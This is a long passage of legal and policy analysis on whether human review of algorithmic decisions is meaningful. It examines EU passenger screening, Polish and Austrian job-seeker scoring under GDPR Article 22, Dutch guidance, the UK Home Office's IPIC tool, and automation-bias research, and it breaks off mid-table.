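The Court's other reason was that the workings of AI can be so opaque that nobody can tell why a program produced a particular hit. An official who knows that a rule flagged a last-minute cash payment can look for an innocent explanation, but wouldn't know what needed explaining if given only a model's score. The human review could then become redundant. The passenger would also lose an effective remedy, because it would be hard to show that a hit was discriminatory if nobody could say what caused it.

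The scope of the exclusion is less clear. A model that engineers trained once, tested and then froze doesn't modify itself, so the words about self-learning may not cover it. Yet its hits could be just as hard to explain, and the Court's reasoning about opacity would apply to them. Units may also analyse past records to create or update their criteria. Software could perhaps suggest a new rule that officials then examine and adopt in writing. That would keep the criteria fixed and readable, although the officials would need to understand the rule before adopting it.

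### Doubts about the human check

*Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022), published by the European digital rights network EDRi, criticises the Court's ruling and objects that the system treats all travellers as suspects until databases and algorithms have cleared them. Even perfect human review would not answer this objection, because it begins only after the software has screened everyone. The Court accepts that screening everyone can be justified if the aim is serious enough and the limits are strict enough, so the disagreement is mainly about whether the aim justifies the intrusion.

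The Court expects officials to detect discrimination when they review hits, but they can rarely see it in a single file. If a rule about routes flags mostly people of one ethnic origin, each hit may look reasonable on its own, and the pattern appears only across hundreds of them. The Directive also forbids units to process data revealing race or religion, which protects passengers but leaves staff without the figures that would show the pattern most directly. Statistical checks by an independent supervisor would probably detect discrimination better than asking each reviewer to be alert.

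The judgment also departs from the Directive's text. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the case, describes how severely the Court curtailed powers that the text expressly grants. The Court added detail too, including standards for the review. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, lists these standards as safeguards against passing false suspicions to the police, and most of them come from the judgment. Article 6(5) requires a person to review each hit but does not specify the two questions to ask or the suspicion required. The safeguard therefore works only if national rules repeat the Court's standards.

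National courts have begun to apply the judgment. In December 2022 an administrative court in Wiesbaden held that the German federal police office had processed claimants' passenger data unlawfully. The Belgian Constitutional Court annulled parts of the Belgian law in October 2023. These rulings dealt largely with the scope of the systems, such as which flights and purposes they cover, and provide little evidence of how well officials review hits.

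One of the judgment's privacy protections may cause more false hits. The Court ruled that units may not keep every passenger's data for five years, and that after six months they may keep only the data of people for whom there is objective evidence of a risk. But the Directive lets a unit keep a record of a disproved hit only while it still holds the underlying data. A man who shares a name with a fugitive and flies once a year may therefore trigger the same hit every time, and an official must clear him again.

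In December 2024 EU legislators adopted new rules on advance passenger information, the identity details in a travel document, which airlines will have to collect mainly by machine. A reviewer with a reliable date of birth and passport number can quickly tell apart two people with the same name. The new data will help much less with hits from targeting rules, where the reviewer must judge whether the journey itself is suspicious.

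### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, a general law on AI systems, takes a similar approach to systems it classes as high-risk, including some that police and border authorities use. *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output in any particular situation, and to stop the system. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias.

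Awareness is a modest requirement. Skitka's students and the physicians trained in AI literacy met it, and wrong outputs still misled them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing can't easily handle such duties. An inspector can confirm that a warning about automation bias appears on the screen, but not that it changes anyone's decisions.

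A passenger unit could measure this more directly by adding invented bookings with known answers to the queue and counting how many false hits its staff confirm. The count would give an estimate of *e* in the formula above, which neither the Commission's statistics nor the logs provide. Airport security already uses a similar method, in which software inserts images of fake weapons into the X-rays that baggage screeners examine.

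Article 14 has a firmer rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover passenger records, but the 6,000 hits can illustrate what a second reviewer could add. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 5% of false hits and wrongly discards 5% of sound ones. One reviewer would pass on 250 wrongly flagged people. A second, working independently on the hits the first had confirmed, would cut that to about 13. This would require 1,200 more reviews and raise the number of sound hits lost from 50 to about 98.

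The word "separately" matters because a second person who sees the first one's verdict may agree with it for that reason alone, and most of the gain is lost. *Article 14* also lets EU or national law drop the second confirmation if the legislator considers it disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where errors may do the most harm.

Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. The law firm DLA Piper recommends that organisations also record and analyse overrides, and use patterns of disagreement to improve the system. The Court's rule for passenger units is broader in one respect, because it also requires documentation of the hits that staff confirmed.

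These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that took effect on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most uses, including law enforcement and migration. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new date is fixed, so organisations should not count on another extension. The Act generally covers systems already in use before that date only if their design later changes significantly. Public authorities must eventually make their older systems comply, and the original Act gave them until August 2030.

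Passenger screening may remain outside the Act even then, because the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. The Court left roughly that kind of screening in place. A unit that used a trained model could fall under the Act, but it would first have to show that the 2022 judgment allowed the model. For most passengers, the relevant rules are therefore the Directive and the judgment, which both already apply.

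## Job-seeker scores in Poland and Austria

Employment offices rarely have enough money to give every unemployed person training or a subsidised job, so some have used software to help decide who gets them. From 2014 to 2019, Poland scored all its unemployed people with a questionnaire. Austria developed a statistical model, but its data protection authority stopped the project in 2020, before nationwide use began. Staff in both countries could override the software's advice, though Polish clerks almost never did. Austrian judges had to decide whether the power to override a score is enough to make the decision a human one.

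### Three profiles in Poland

At the local job centre, a clerk asked each unemployed person 24 questions, some about circumstances such as age, education and disability, and others about how ready the person seemed to look for work. Software added up points for the answers and used the total to place the person in one of three profiles. People in the first profile supposedly needed little more than job offers, and those in the second could use most of the available programmes. People in the third, whom the tool rated furthest from work, could use few of them. Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the third profile, according to *Poland*, an article by the Berlin research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. The tool therefore made some of the people who most needed help less likely to get it.

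*What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, a study of the scoring, describes it as a supposedly neutral, purely technical tool. Its designers meant it to advise clerks, who would make the final decision. A clerk who agreed with the profile had nothing more to do, while one who disagreed had to replace the software's result and answer for the change.

Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights organisation, collected statistics from 100 labour offices and interviewed officials and unemployed people. Its figure for how often clerks changed a profile is usually quoted as 0.58%, or about one case in 170.

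That number probably understates how often clerks influenced the result. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, reports that for many clerks the computer was the "definitive decision-maker", while others treated the profile as one part of a broader diagnosis. Some adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person expected. A clerk could do this by choosing a different answer during the interview, so that the software calculated the desired profile and the statistics showed no override. These adjustments may have helped individuals, but they left no reasons on file and didn't alert the ministry that its tool was failing.

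Overrides were rare, but many job centres were dissatisfied with the tool. In a government evaluation cited by AlgorithmWatch, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% thought the system should change. Unemployed people had even less influence over the result. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska argue in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling shut many people out of programmes and deprived them of a right of appeal. Many complained anyway under general administrative law.

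Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the profiling system in the Constitutional Court, mainly arguing that parliament, not the government, should have decided what data it could use. The court agreed in June 2018, and the government abolished profiling the following year. No Polish court had to decide whether clerks were still making the decision when they changed only one profile in 170.

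### Austria's model and the adviser's final say

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, began work in 2016 on the Labour Market Opportunities Assistance System, or AMAS. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), lists the ten items of data it used:

- age group, sex and nationality group
- education, occupational group and previous career
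- health impairments and caring duties
- the regional labour market and how long the AMS had been handling the person's case

AMAS used these to calculate the probability that the person would be in work for a set number of days within a set period. The version its developers published in 2018 rated people's prospects as high if they had more than a 66% chance of working at least 90 days in the next seven months, and low if they had less than a 25% chance of working at least 180 days in the next two years. It put everyone else in a middle group.

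The groups affected what help people could get. The AMS wanted to place people with high prospects quickly and to give the middle group the most intensive support. People with low prospects could still use 90% to 95% of the support measures but not expensive specialist training, according to PPC Land's trade-press report *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*.

Advisers sometimes had good reasons to depart from the score. AMAS didn't include motivation, addiction, debt or housing, and it recorded education in only three levels. An adviser who learned that a woman had just lost her home, or that she held a specialist qualification in a trade short of workers, had the kind of case-specific information that Meehl thought could justify an override.

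The AMS guideline required advisers to use the score as a starting point, discuss the person's prospects with them and then decide. If the job-seeker disagreed with the adviser's assessment, the adviser had to record the disagreement in the support agreement. The court mentions no similar duty for advisers to record why they had accepted a score.

### The ban and the first appeal

In August 2020 the data protection authority prohibited the AMS from using AMAS from 1 January 2021, the day the system was due to become mandatory, unless there was a proper legal basis by then. The authority also relied on Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply if the decision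 is necessary for a contract, permitted by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

The authority accepted that the AMS's internal guidelines gave advisers the final decision. But it argued that the guidelines did not bind the AMS, that nobody could review compliance with them, and that advisers might rely on the score alone in some cases. It added that shorter interviews made such reliance more likely.

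The AMS appealed, and in December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban. It read "solely" in Article 22 literally, so the article covered only decisions made without any human involvement. In the court's view, if advisers routinely copied the score because they were short of time, that called into question the AMS's supervision of its staff, not the lawfulness of the system. On this reading, almost any organisation could avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on each decision.

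### What SCHUFA changed

The authority appealed in turn, and the Supreme Administrative Court waited for the Court of Justice of the EU to decide a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan and sent it to a bank, which decided whether to lend. The Court of Justice had to determine whether SCHUFA's calculation was itself an automated decision.

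In its judgment of 7 December 2023 (C-634/21), the Court of Justice held that it had, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The Supreme Administrative Court's ruling reproduces the reasoning, which takes Article 22's three conditions in turn:

1. There must be a decision. The Court of Justice gave the word a broad meaning, so that it includes calculating a score.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. This was true of the score, because software alone produced it.
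3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. It did, because the bank's conduct depended heavily on the score.

The bank employee no longer matters under the second condition, because the score itself now counts as the decision. How the employee uses the score matters only under the third condition. The formal question of whether a person took part is therefore replaced by the factual question of how much that person relied on the software.

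The Court of Justice feared that a narrower reading of "decision" would leave a gap in people's protection. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, the applicant could not use the GDPR to make SCHUFA explain the score, and the bank generally could not explain it either.

The German court that referred the case had found that when a consumer applied for a loan, an insufficient score led the bank to refuse in almost all cases. This finding is much like an override rate. The Court of Justice treated it as evidence that the score guided the bank's conduct, but did not say how many exceptions a bank would have to make to change the Court's conclusion. The wording doesn't settle the threshold either, since the German text uses *maßgeblich*, which is closer to "decisively" than to "strongly".

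### Why the final say did not settle the case

Two weeks later, on 21 December 2023, the Supreme Administrative Court set aside the lower court's decision. It ruled against the data protection authority on one point, holding that Austrian law described the AMS's tasks clearly enough to let it process this data, including health data. But it treated Article 22 as a separate question and found that the lower court had applied the wrong test.

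In paragraph 80 the court explains that AMAS can be an automated decision even though advisers have the final say, since the lender in SCHUFA had the final say too. It also accepts that, because of training and instructions, advisers might not have relied exclusively on the score, but the score could still have been decisive. An adviser may interview each person for half an hour, consider five other facts and still always choose the group shown on the screen.

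In SCHUFA, the scorer and the decider were separate companies, so applying the judgment to the AMS takes a further step. The AMS both calculated the scores and made the decisions, so a job-seeker would have known whom to ask for an explanation, and the gap in legal protection that worried the Court of Justice was smaller. The Austrian court focused on a different danger, that the calculation would be only formally separate from the decision it largely determines. That danger is just as real inside one organisation. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025) single out the Austrian ruling in their legal analysis of algorithms in public administration.

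The Supreme Administrative Court returned the case because the lower court had not established what else advisers considered, how much weight they gave it, or how they were supposed to use the score. It did not rule that AMAS was unlawful. If the score was decisive, Article 22 prohibited AMAS unless an exception applied, and the court saw none in the law governing the AMS.

### The second ruling on AMAS

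On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS again, this time after examining how advisers were meant to work. PPC Land's account shows what it relied on:

- **Instructions.** Advisers always interviewed the job-seeker before making an assessment. The court found them "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the score in individual cases.
- **Training.** The AMS taught advisers to look for facts that the model left out, such as debts, housing and detailed qualifications.
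- **Information.** Advisers could read an explanation of each classification, and every regional office had someone to check results that looked implausible.
- **Control.** The software could not overwrite an adviser's correction. The AMS also tracked corrections so that it could step in if advisers routinely accepted the score.

The authority cited expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendations without using their discretion. The court answered that the AMS had taken enough precautions and that nothing indicated advisers would still treat the score as decisive.

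This is much better evidence than a bare statement that a person decides, but most of it describes what advisers were supposed to do. The tracking of corrections could have shown what they did, yet PPC Land gives no figure for how often advisers changed a score during the pilot, which began in late 2018. The court's answer to the concern about short interviews is also weak, because an instruction to consider someone's debts and housing is of little use if the appointment is too short to ask about them.

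According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the court did not allow an ordinary appeal, but the authority could still try an extraordinary one. The victory has no practical use for the AMS. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the head of the AMS, Johannes Kopf, said it had to delete everything connected with AMAS in autumn 2020 and so lost almost all of an investment of about €2.5 million. He also said that the AMS would not revive the system and that one would probably use AI for the task today.

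Austrian judges also ask how heavily a decision depends on a score in cases about private companies. According to a Verwaltungsgerichtshof ruling (2026) in a credit-score case, the lower court had asked only whether the score was decisive for the contract, and had found on the evidence that it was a decisive factor in how the company then dealt with the customer.

### Guidance from the Dutch regulator

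In July 2025 the Dutch data protection authority published guidance on making human intervention meaningful, a standard that British law now uses too. Its consultation draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), quotes a complaint that scarce court precedents make the task harder, and it looks to Article 14 of the AI Act for help. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) summarises the final version, which covers four areas:

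| Area | What the organisation should provide |
|---|---|
| People | Assessors who understand the system and consider relevant factors beyond its inputs |
| Technology | A clear display that presents data in context and counters automation bias |
| Process | Enough time, a manageable workload and real authority to override |
| Governance | Written policies, training and monitoring, including of override rates |

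The guidance goes further than the AMS's instructions and training because it covers workload, the point on which the Austrian authority lost. It does not explain how few overrides are too few. The press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), says the guidance does not address when an output counts as a "decision" or when it affects someone significantly, which leaves the central question in SCHUFA open. An organisation could follow all of the advice and still face an argument that its score was the decision.

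That tension had already come up in Dutch politics. In October 2024 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised that public bodies may use software to select people for checks without a specific law if a meaningful human assessment follows. They must also investigate the risk of discrimination beforehand and reassess it periodically. The Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2025) records that a member of parliament asked whether SCHUFA was stricter than this. In August 2025 a letter from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) listed the conditions for such selection tools. One condition reduces the conflict by allowing a selection to have significant consequences for someone only after the human intervention.

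The Dutch tax administration (Belastingdienst) has struggled to meet that standard. In its response to the regulator, it summarises one concern as a lack of meaningful human intervention after some selections, or an inability so far to prove that it took place. It therefore had a problem even where staff might have been checking properly. In the AMAS case, by contrast, the lack of signs that advisers deferred to the score helped the AMS. The Dutch approach fits the GDPR better, because organisations must be able to demonstrate compliance, as the Court of Justice repeated in SCHUFA.

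### Whether few overrides only mean a good score

An employment office with a low override rate can argue that its staff seldom override the score because it is usually right. That might also explain why the caseworker accepted 2,000 recommendations in a row.

Clerks changed 0.58% of the Polish tool's profiles, or 58 in every 10,000. To show how good the tool would have had to be to justify so few changes, the table assumes that all 58 were right and varies how many profiles a careful check would have changed.

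| Profiles a careful check would change | Wrong profiles left in place | Share of wrong profiles that clerks caught |
|---|---|---|
| 58 | 0 | 100% |
| 200 | 142 | 29% |
| 500 | 442 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 942 | 6% |

The clerks did a thorough job only if the tool put about 99.4% of people in the right profile. That accuracy would be remarkable for a points system with 24 questions, and it is hard to reconcile with so many job centres calling the tool useless. But they may have found it useless for reasons other than inaccuracy, and clerks who adjusted answers during interviews may have corrected some errors before they reached the statistics.

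Outsiders had trouble checking the tool's quality. In *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska point out that restricted access to algorithms often makes it impossible to know whether their developers applied the statistics correctly or used reliable data. Seeing who later finds work doesn't show which individual scores were wrong either. If a man given a 20% chance of finding work gets a job, his score may still have been right, because one in five people with that score should get one.

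The argument is weaker as an answer to Article 22, which doesn't depend on whether a score is accurate. The decision is automated when advisers put people in whatever group the screen shows, even if the score is excellent, but not when they assess each person independently and happen to agree with the score 99% of the time. Both practices can produce the same override rate, so a low rate can justify an investigation but can't prove rubber-stamping by itself.

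The rate is more useful when an office breaks it down by score group and by adviser. SCHUFA concerned people with insufficient scores, and an average can hide how staff treat them. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 job-seekers are in the low group and advisers change 58 scores, all of them in the other groups. The overall rate is still 0.58%, but nobody has left the low group, which excludes people from expensive training. If two advisers see similar people and one changes 5% of scores while the other changes none in three years, a supervisor should read some of the second adviser's files. Time per case also limits what advisers can learn, since nobody can explore someone's debts, housing and health in a five-minute interview.

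An office could measure reliance by giving advisers the same closed case files with different scores attached. If most advisers choose the middle group when the score is "medium" and the low group when it is "low", they are relying heavily on the score, whatever their instructions say. If their choices barely change, a low override rate in daily work is much less worrying. Advisers may be more careful when they know it is a test, so the result would probably understate their reliance. Since the files are closed, no job-seeker would lose a training place because of an invented score.

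## The Home Office tool that asks for reasons only when its advice is rejected

The British Home Office, which runs the immigration system, uses software called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to search the records of people subject to immigration control and recommend cases for enforcement staff to act on. Officials must choose a reason when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one, an imbalance also found in the Polish profiling tool.

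Privacy International, a London charity that campaigns against the misuse of personal data, spent a year requesting documents about IPIC before the Home Office released some of them in 2024. On 18 August 2025 it complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator. The training guides attached to its complaint show what officials do on screen. The best evidence on whether having to explain only one choice changes what people choose comes from doctors prescribing antibiotics.

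### How IPIC chooses cases

IPIC uses business rules written by the Home Office, not a trained model. Each rule includes or excludes people according to set conditions. Most of these conditions are secret, but a hypothetical rule might select people with failed appeals, a valid passport and no pending application, and propose that an official consider them for removal. According to the Home Office's evidence in the ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), a rule searches the widest possible pool of records. Managers can then narrow the results to suit their priorities, and the software lists the remaining cases in order.

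The recommendations cover detention, removal, voluntary departure, emergency travel documents, digital reporting and the denial of services, among other areas of immigration enforcement (Privacy International, 2025). The data can include a person's health, vulnerabilities and time in detention, as well as information from GPS ankle tags, according to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*.

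As with targeting rules for air passengers, confirming that a rule's conditions are met shows only that the software read the record correctly. The official still has to decide whether the action suits the person, who may have become seriously ill since the record was last updated.

The Home Office keeps the details secret because it fears people would arrange their affairs to rank low on the list. Privacy International responds that knowing which decisions the tool informs would not reveal how it selects people. It also says the Home Office doesn't tell migrants that the tool is processing their data. If so, a person wrongly selected by a rule depends almost entirely on the official to notice the mistake.

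### Accepting, rejecting or waiting

One of the annexed guides, the Home Office's *IPIC* (2023), is for staff who deal with offenders and with people who must report regularly to the authorities. The user picks a region, one or more actions and a range of reporting dates, and can also filter by nationality and reporting centre. The tool then lists recommended cases, and the user works from the top. Each case opens on the person's details and has tabs for other information, such as vulnerability.

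Before deciding, the user must also look the person up in the Home Office's main casework systems, CID and Atlas, and read the notes there. IPIC then offers three choices:

| Choice | Reason required in IPIC | Further explanation | Work outside IPIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | None | None | Record updates and book the action in Atlas |
| Reject | At least one from a list | Optional but "desirable", and expected if the reason isn't listed | Record updates in CID or Atlas |
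| Place on hold | One from a list | Optional but "desirable", and expected for "other" | Record updates in CID or Atlas |

Privacy International says officials must provide an explanation when they reject a recommendation. That is a fair description, but under this guide ticking a box is usually enough. Accepting the recommendation is the only choice that requires no reason. Officials who place a case on hold must also give one, even if they are merely unsure.

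Accepting a recommendation may not be less work overall, because the official then has to book the action in Atlas, which may take longer than ticking a box. An official who has a long queue and dislikes paperwork might even prefer to reject. The extra step on the rejection screen pushes officials towards acceptance, but whether it outweighs the work that follows acceptance depends on how the office divides that work and on what managers expect. Privacy International suspects that casework backlogs and "punishing targets" encourage rubber-stamping.

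Privacy International found that officials also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance, possibly because staff may already have acted on an accepted case elsewhere. An unsure official might prefer to reject, since that is easier to undo. But an official who accepts a case and later finds a medical report in the notes has less time to correct the entry, and a wrongly accepted case can lead to detention. If one choice is to stay open longer, it should be the one that does more harm when it is wrong. The earlier cut-off doesn't force the Home Office to act, however, since an official still has to book the action separately.

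The instruction to read Atlas is the strongest safeguard in the guide, since other caseworkers' notes may contain facts that no business rule considers. But Atlas is a Home Office record, not independent evidence about the person. Privacy International refers to thousands of cases in which the Home Office listed people under the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. If IPIC draws on a faulty Atlas entry, an official who compares the two will find no discrepancy. Only a note, a document or a conversation with the person could expose the mistake.

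### Recommendations only

The Home Office says that IPIC makes recommendations and Home Office staff make the decisions. It told the regulator that it encourages staff to reject a recommendation when they think the recommended action is inappropriate, and that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting. It also said that IPIC does no profiling, and that accepting a recommendation has no effect until someone enters the action in the casework system.

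The lack of targets matters because a target like the one reported at UnitedHealth limits overrides. But a department can press staff to process more cases without telling them which button to choose. The Home Office also checks a random sample of data from its business rules each year, which can reveal a badly written rule but not whether officials read the notes before accepting the tool's advice.

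The Home Office told the regulator that IPIC only recommends which case a caseworker should take up next, but in the same evidence it explained that accepting a recommendation means "the immigration action is appropriate" and rejecting one means the action is not appropriate. Agreeing to open a file next decides very little, but agreeing that a person is suitable for removal goes a long way towards deciding the outcome, even if a colleague carries out the remaining steps. The Home Office says that the rules play no part in decisions to impose removal directions, grant immigration bail or set bail conditions. Privacy International says that the training materials refer to returns and to the conditions of people on bail. Both statements could be true if IPIC proposes people for an action and a separate official makes the formal decision.

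In November 2024 the Information Commissioner, who heads the ICO, ruled that the Home Office could withhold parts of the documents under freedom of information law. He agreed with the Home Office that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool, and found that the user guides supported this. He did not decide whether officials' checks meet data protection law, a question raised in a complaint nine months later.

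In its complaint, Privacy International asks the Information Commissioner to investigate and to order the Home Office to stop processing data with IPIC and with a second tool, which advises on GPS tags. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reports that he is investigating, though it quotes no statement from his office. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025) sets out the legal claims but gives no outcome. An earlier Privacy International complaint led the ICO to take enforcement action against the Home Office over GPS tagging.

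### What British law means by human involvement

The complaint relied on the UK's version of Article 22 of the GDPR, the rule at issue in the Austrian case. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". In judging this, the organisation must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision through profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics or behaviour. The Home Office's claim that IPIC does no profiling therefore matters more under the new articles, although the absence of profiling would not prove that an official had done a real check.

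The word "meaningful" makes clear that a signature alone is not enough, which the Austrian court in the first AMAS ruling had doubted. The Act doesn't specify how much time an official needs or how often they must disagree, but it lets ministers make regulations on which kinds of involvement count. The ICO's guidance on AI and data protection, written for the old Article 22, gives more detail. Under it, reviewers should have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation. They should weigh and interpret it, consider all the available data and other factors, and not apply it as a matter of routine.

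British courts are not bound by the SCHUFA judgment, which came after Brexit and treated a credit score as a decision in itself. The British wording focuses instead on the person who takes the decision, which may help the Home Office because a court would look first at what the official did after IPIC produced its list.

The Act also now lets organisations make many significant decisions by software alone, if they inform people, let them make representations and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Decisions that use specially protected data, such as health data, still fall under a stricter rule, which requires either the person's explicit consent or both a contractual or legal basis and a substantial public interest. Since IPIC can process health data, the Home Office would probably need to meet the stricter rule in those cases if its officials' checks turned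 out not to be meaningful.

Several facts favour the Home Office. Officials must consult another system, they can reject a recommendation without a supervisor's permission as far as the guide shows, and no action follows automatically. But an organisation must also be able to demonstrate that it complies, and an acceptance without reasons is poor evidence that an official checked the recommendation. Jeremy Bloom, a solicitor at Duncan Lewis, said in Privacy International's announcement that officials sometimes accept IPIC's recommendations without giving any reasons, including in cases of people in immigration detention. The Home Office might answer that it records its reasons elsewhere, for example in the written reasons it must give detained people for their detention. But those reasons explain why the law allows the detention, and may not show whether the official considered anything that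 IPIC had left out.

The complaint also covers the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which calculates a "harm score" that determines how long a person on immigration bail must wear an ankle tag before moving to a handheld device. Privacy International concludes from the documents it has seen that staff seem to do little more than enter information and check whether the minimum period has passed. If that is right, they have less room for judgment than IPIC's users, who can reject a case because of something in the notes. Computer Weekly reports that the Home Office used the monitoring tool in more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023.

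An older rule of English administrative law supports the same conclusion. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), the House of Lords accepted that a public body may adopt a policy for using its discretion if it stays willing to listen to someone with something new to say. An official who accepts every recommendation without looking at the case could breach that rule too, whatever the Data (Use and Access) Act requires.

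### Making doctors justify an antibiotic

The clearest test of a one-sided duty to explain comes from American primary care. Antibiotics don't help against colds, flu or most cases of bronchitis, but doctors often prescribe them anyway. Meeker, Linder and colleagues randomly assigned 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians, to different combinations of three measures for 18 months (*Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, 2016). One measure suggested other treatments, and another emailed clinicians a comparison of their prescribing with that of their best-performing colleagues.

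The third measure was a duty to explain. When a clinician tried to prescribe an antibiotic for a respiratory infection, the software prompted the clinician for a written justification. It added the answer to the patient's record as an antibiotic justification note, or "no justification given" if the clinician left it blank. Clinicians could avoid the note by cancelling the prescription, so the duty applied only to prescribing.

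In the practices with the justification prompt, unnecessary prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% of the visits in question. It also fell in the control practices, from 24.1% to 13.1%, perhaps because the clinicians knew they were in a study. The prompt therefore accounts for about 7 percentage points of the 18-point fall. Recommending other treatments had no statistically clear effect beyond the fall in the control group, which suggests that advice alone was weaker than having to defend a choice in writing.

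A year later, Linder, Meeker and colleagues (2017) reported what happened in the 12 months after the researchers ended the measures. Unnecessary prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in the justification group and fell from 14.2% to 11.8% in the control group. By then the justification group was no longer clearly better than the control group. Unnecessary prescribing also rose in the practices that had received comparisons with colleagues, but it remained lower than in the control group.

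The prompt seems to have worked mainly by making one choice uncomfortable for clinicians when they made it. If it had taught them which patients need antibiotics, the effect should have lasted longer. So a duty to explain will probably keep affecting decisions for as long as the prompt stays on the screen, but users may not learn much from it.

Conditions in the trial were also unusually favourable. Guidelines already recommended against antibiotics for the diagnoses it measured, so patients were better off without nearly every prescription that the prompt deterred. The IPIC duty deters overrides, and nobody has shown that officials' rejections are usually mistaken. Ticking a box is also a milder demand than writing a sentence that colleagues can read in the patient's record. Doctors in Riyadh dismissed millions of drug warnings with meaningless reasons, which shows that people can get used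 to a weak demand for reasons. The IPIC effect could therefore be much smaller than 7 points.

### Accountability for being right

A duty to explain is one form of accountability, and other forms need not favour either accepting or rejecting the advice. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, reused the simulated flights from Skitka's earlier work on how people rely on a monitoring aid. They told different groups of participants that they would have to account for different things, such as their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, their speed or how well they kept a target on track. Another group was not accountable for anything in particular.

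Participants who were accountable for overall performance or accuracy missed fewer events that the aid failed to announce and followed fewer of its wrong recommendations. Accountability for speed or tracking didn't have this effect. People apparently put their effort into whatever they expected to answer for. An official who expects questions only about rejecting the tool's advice has a reason to avoid those questions, most easily by rejecting the advice less often.

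The same approach was less successful with professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had airline pilots fly simulated scenarios in which automation could mislead them. Making some of the pilots accountable produced no significant improvement. Pilots who said they already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But this finding came from comparing pilots with different attitudes afterwards, so the feeling of responsibility may not have caused the better checking. Careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check the automation.

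Lerner and Tetlock's *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a research review, helps to explain such mixed results. It finds that accountability encourages careful thought mainly when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to a well-informed audience whose view they don't know. It also helps if the audience cares about accuracy and about how people reached the decision. When people know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to shift towards that answer.

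IPIC seems to fail the test in an important respect. Its recommendation is on the screen before the official has considered the case, so the official can guess which decision they won't have to justify. If a supervisor asked for the reasons behind randomly chosen decisions, including those that followed the recommendation and those that rejected it, the process would come closer to the conditions in the review.

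### When the duty helps and when it harms

The effect of a one-sided duty depends on which overrides it removes. An official deciding whether to reject a recommendation weighs two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the chance, in the official's view, that the recommendation is wrong. Accepting a wrong recommendation does harm *W*, and rejecting a sound one does harm *S*. If explaining a rejection costs the official *c* in effort or worry, it makes sense to reject only when

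*pW* > (1 − *p*)*S* + *c*, which is the same as *p* > (*S* + *c*) / (*W* + *S*).

Suppose accepting a wrong recommendation and rejecting a right one each do one unit of harm. Without a duty to explain, the official rejects a recommendation when it is more than 50% likely to be wrong. If the official counts the effort of explaining as 0.2 units of harm, the threshold rises to 60%, so the official now accepts a recommendation that seems 55% likely to be wrong. If officials judge these chances correctly, the duty makes their decisions worse, because it changes only cases in which rejecting was the better choice. It improves decisions only when officials reject too readily, for example because they trust their hunches too much.

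How often officials reject too readily depends partly on how accurate the tool is. Suppose officials who don't have to explain a rejection turn down 60% of wrong recommendations and 10% of sound ones, and that having to explain halves both rates, to 30% and 5%. For 1,000 recommendations, the table compares a tool that is right 96% of the time with one that is right 70% of the time.

| Out of 1,000 recommendations | Tool right 96% of the time | Tool right 70% of the time |
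|---|---|---|
| No duty: sound ones rejected | 96 | 70 |
| No duty: wrong ones accepted | 16 | 120 |
| **No duty: all mistakes** | **112** | **190** |
| Duty: sound ones rejected | 48 | 35 |
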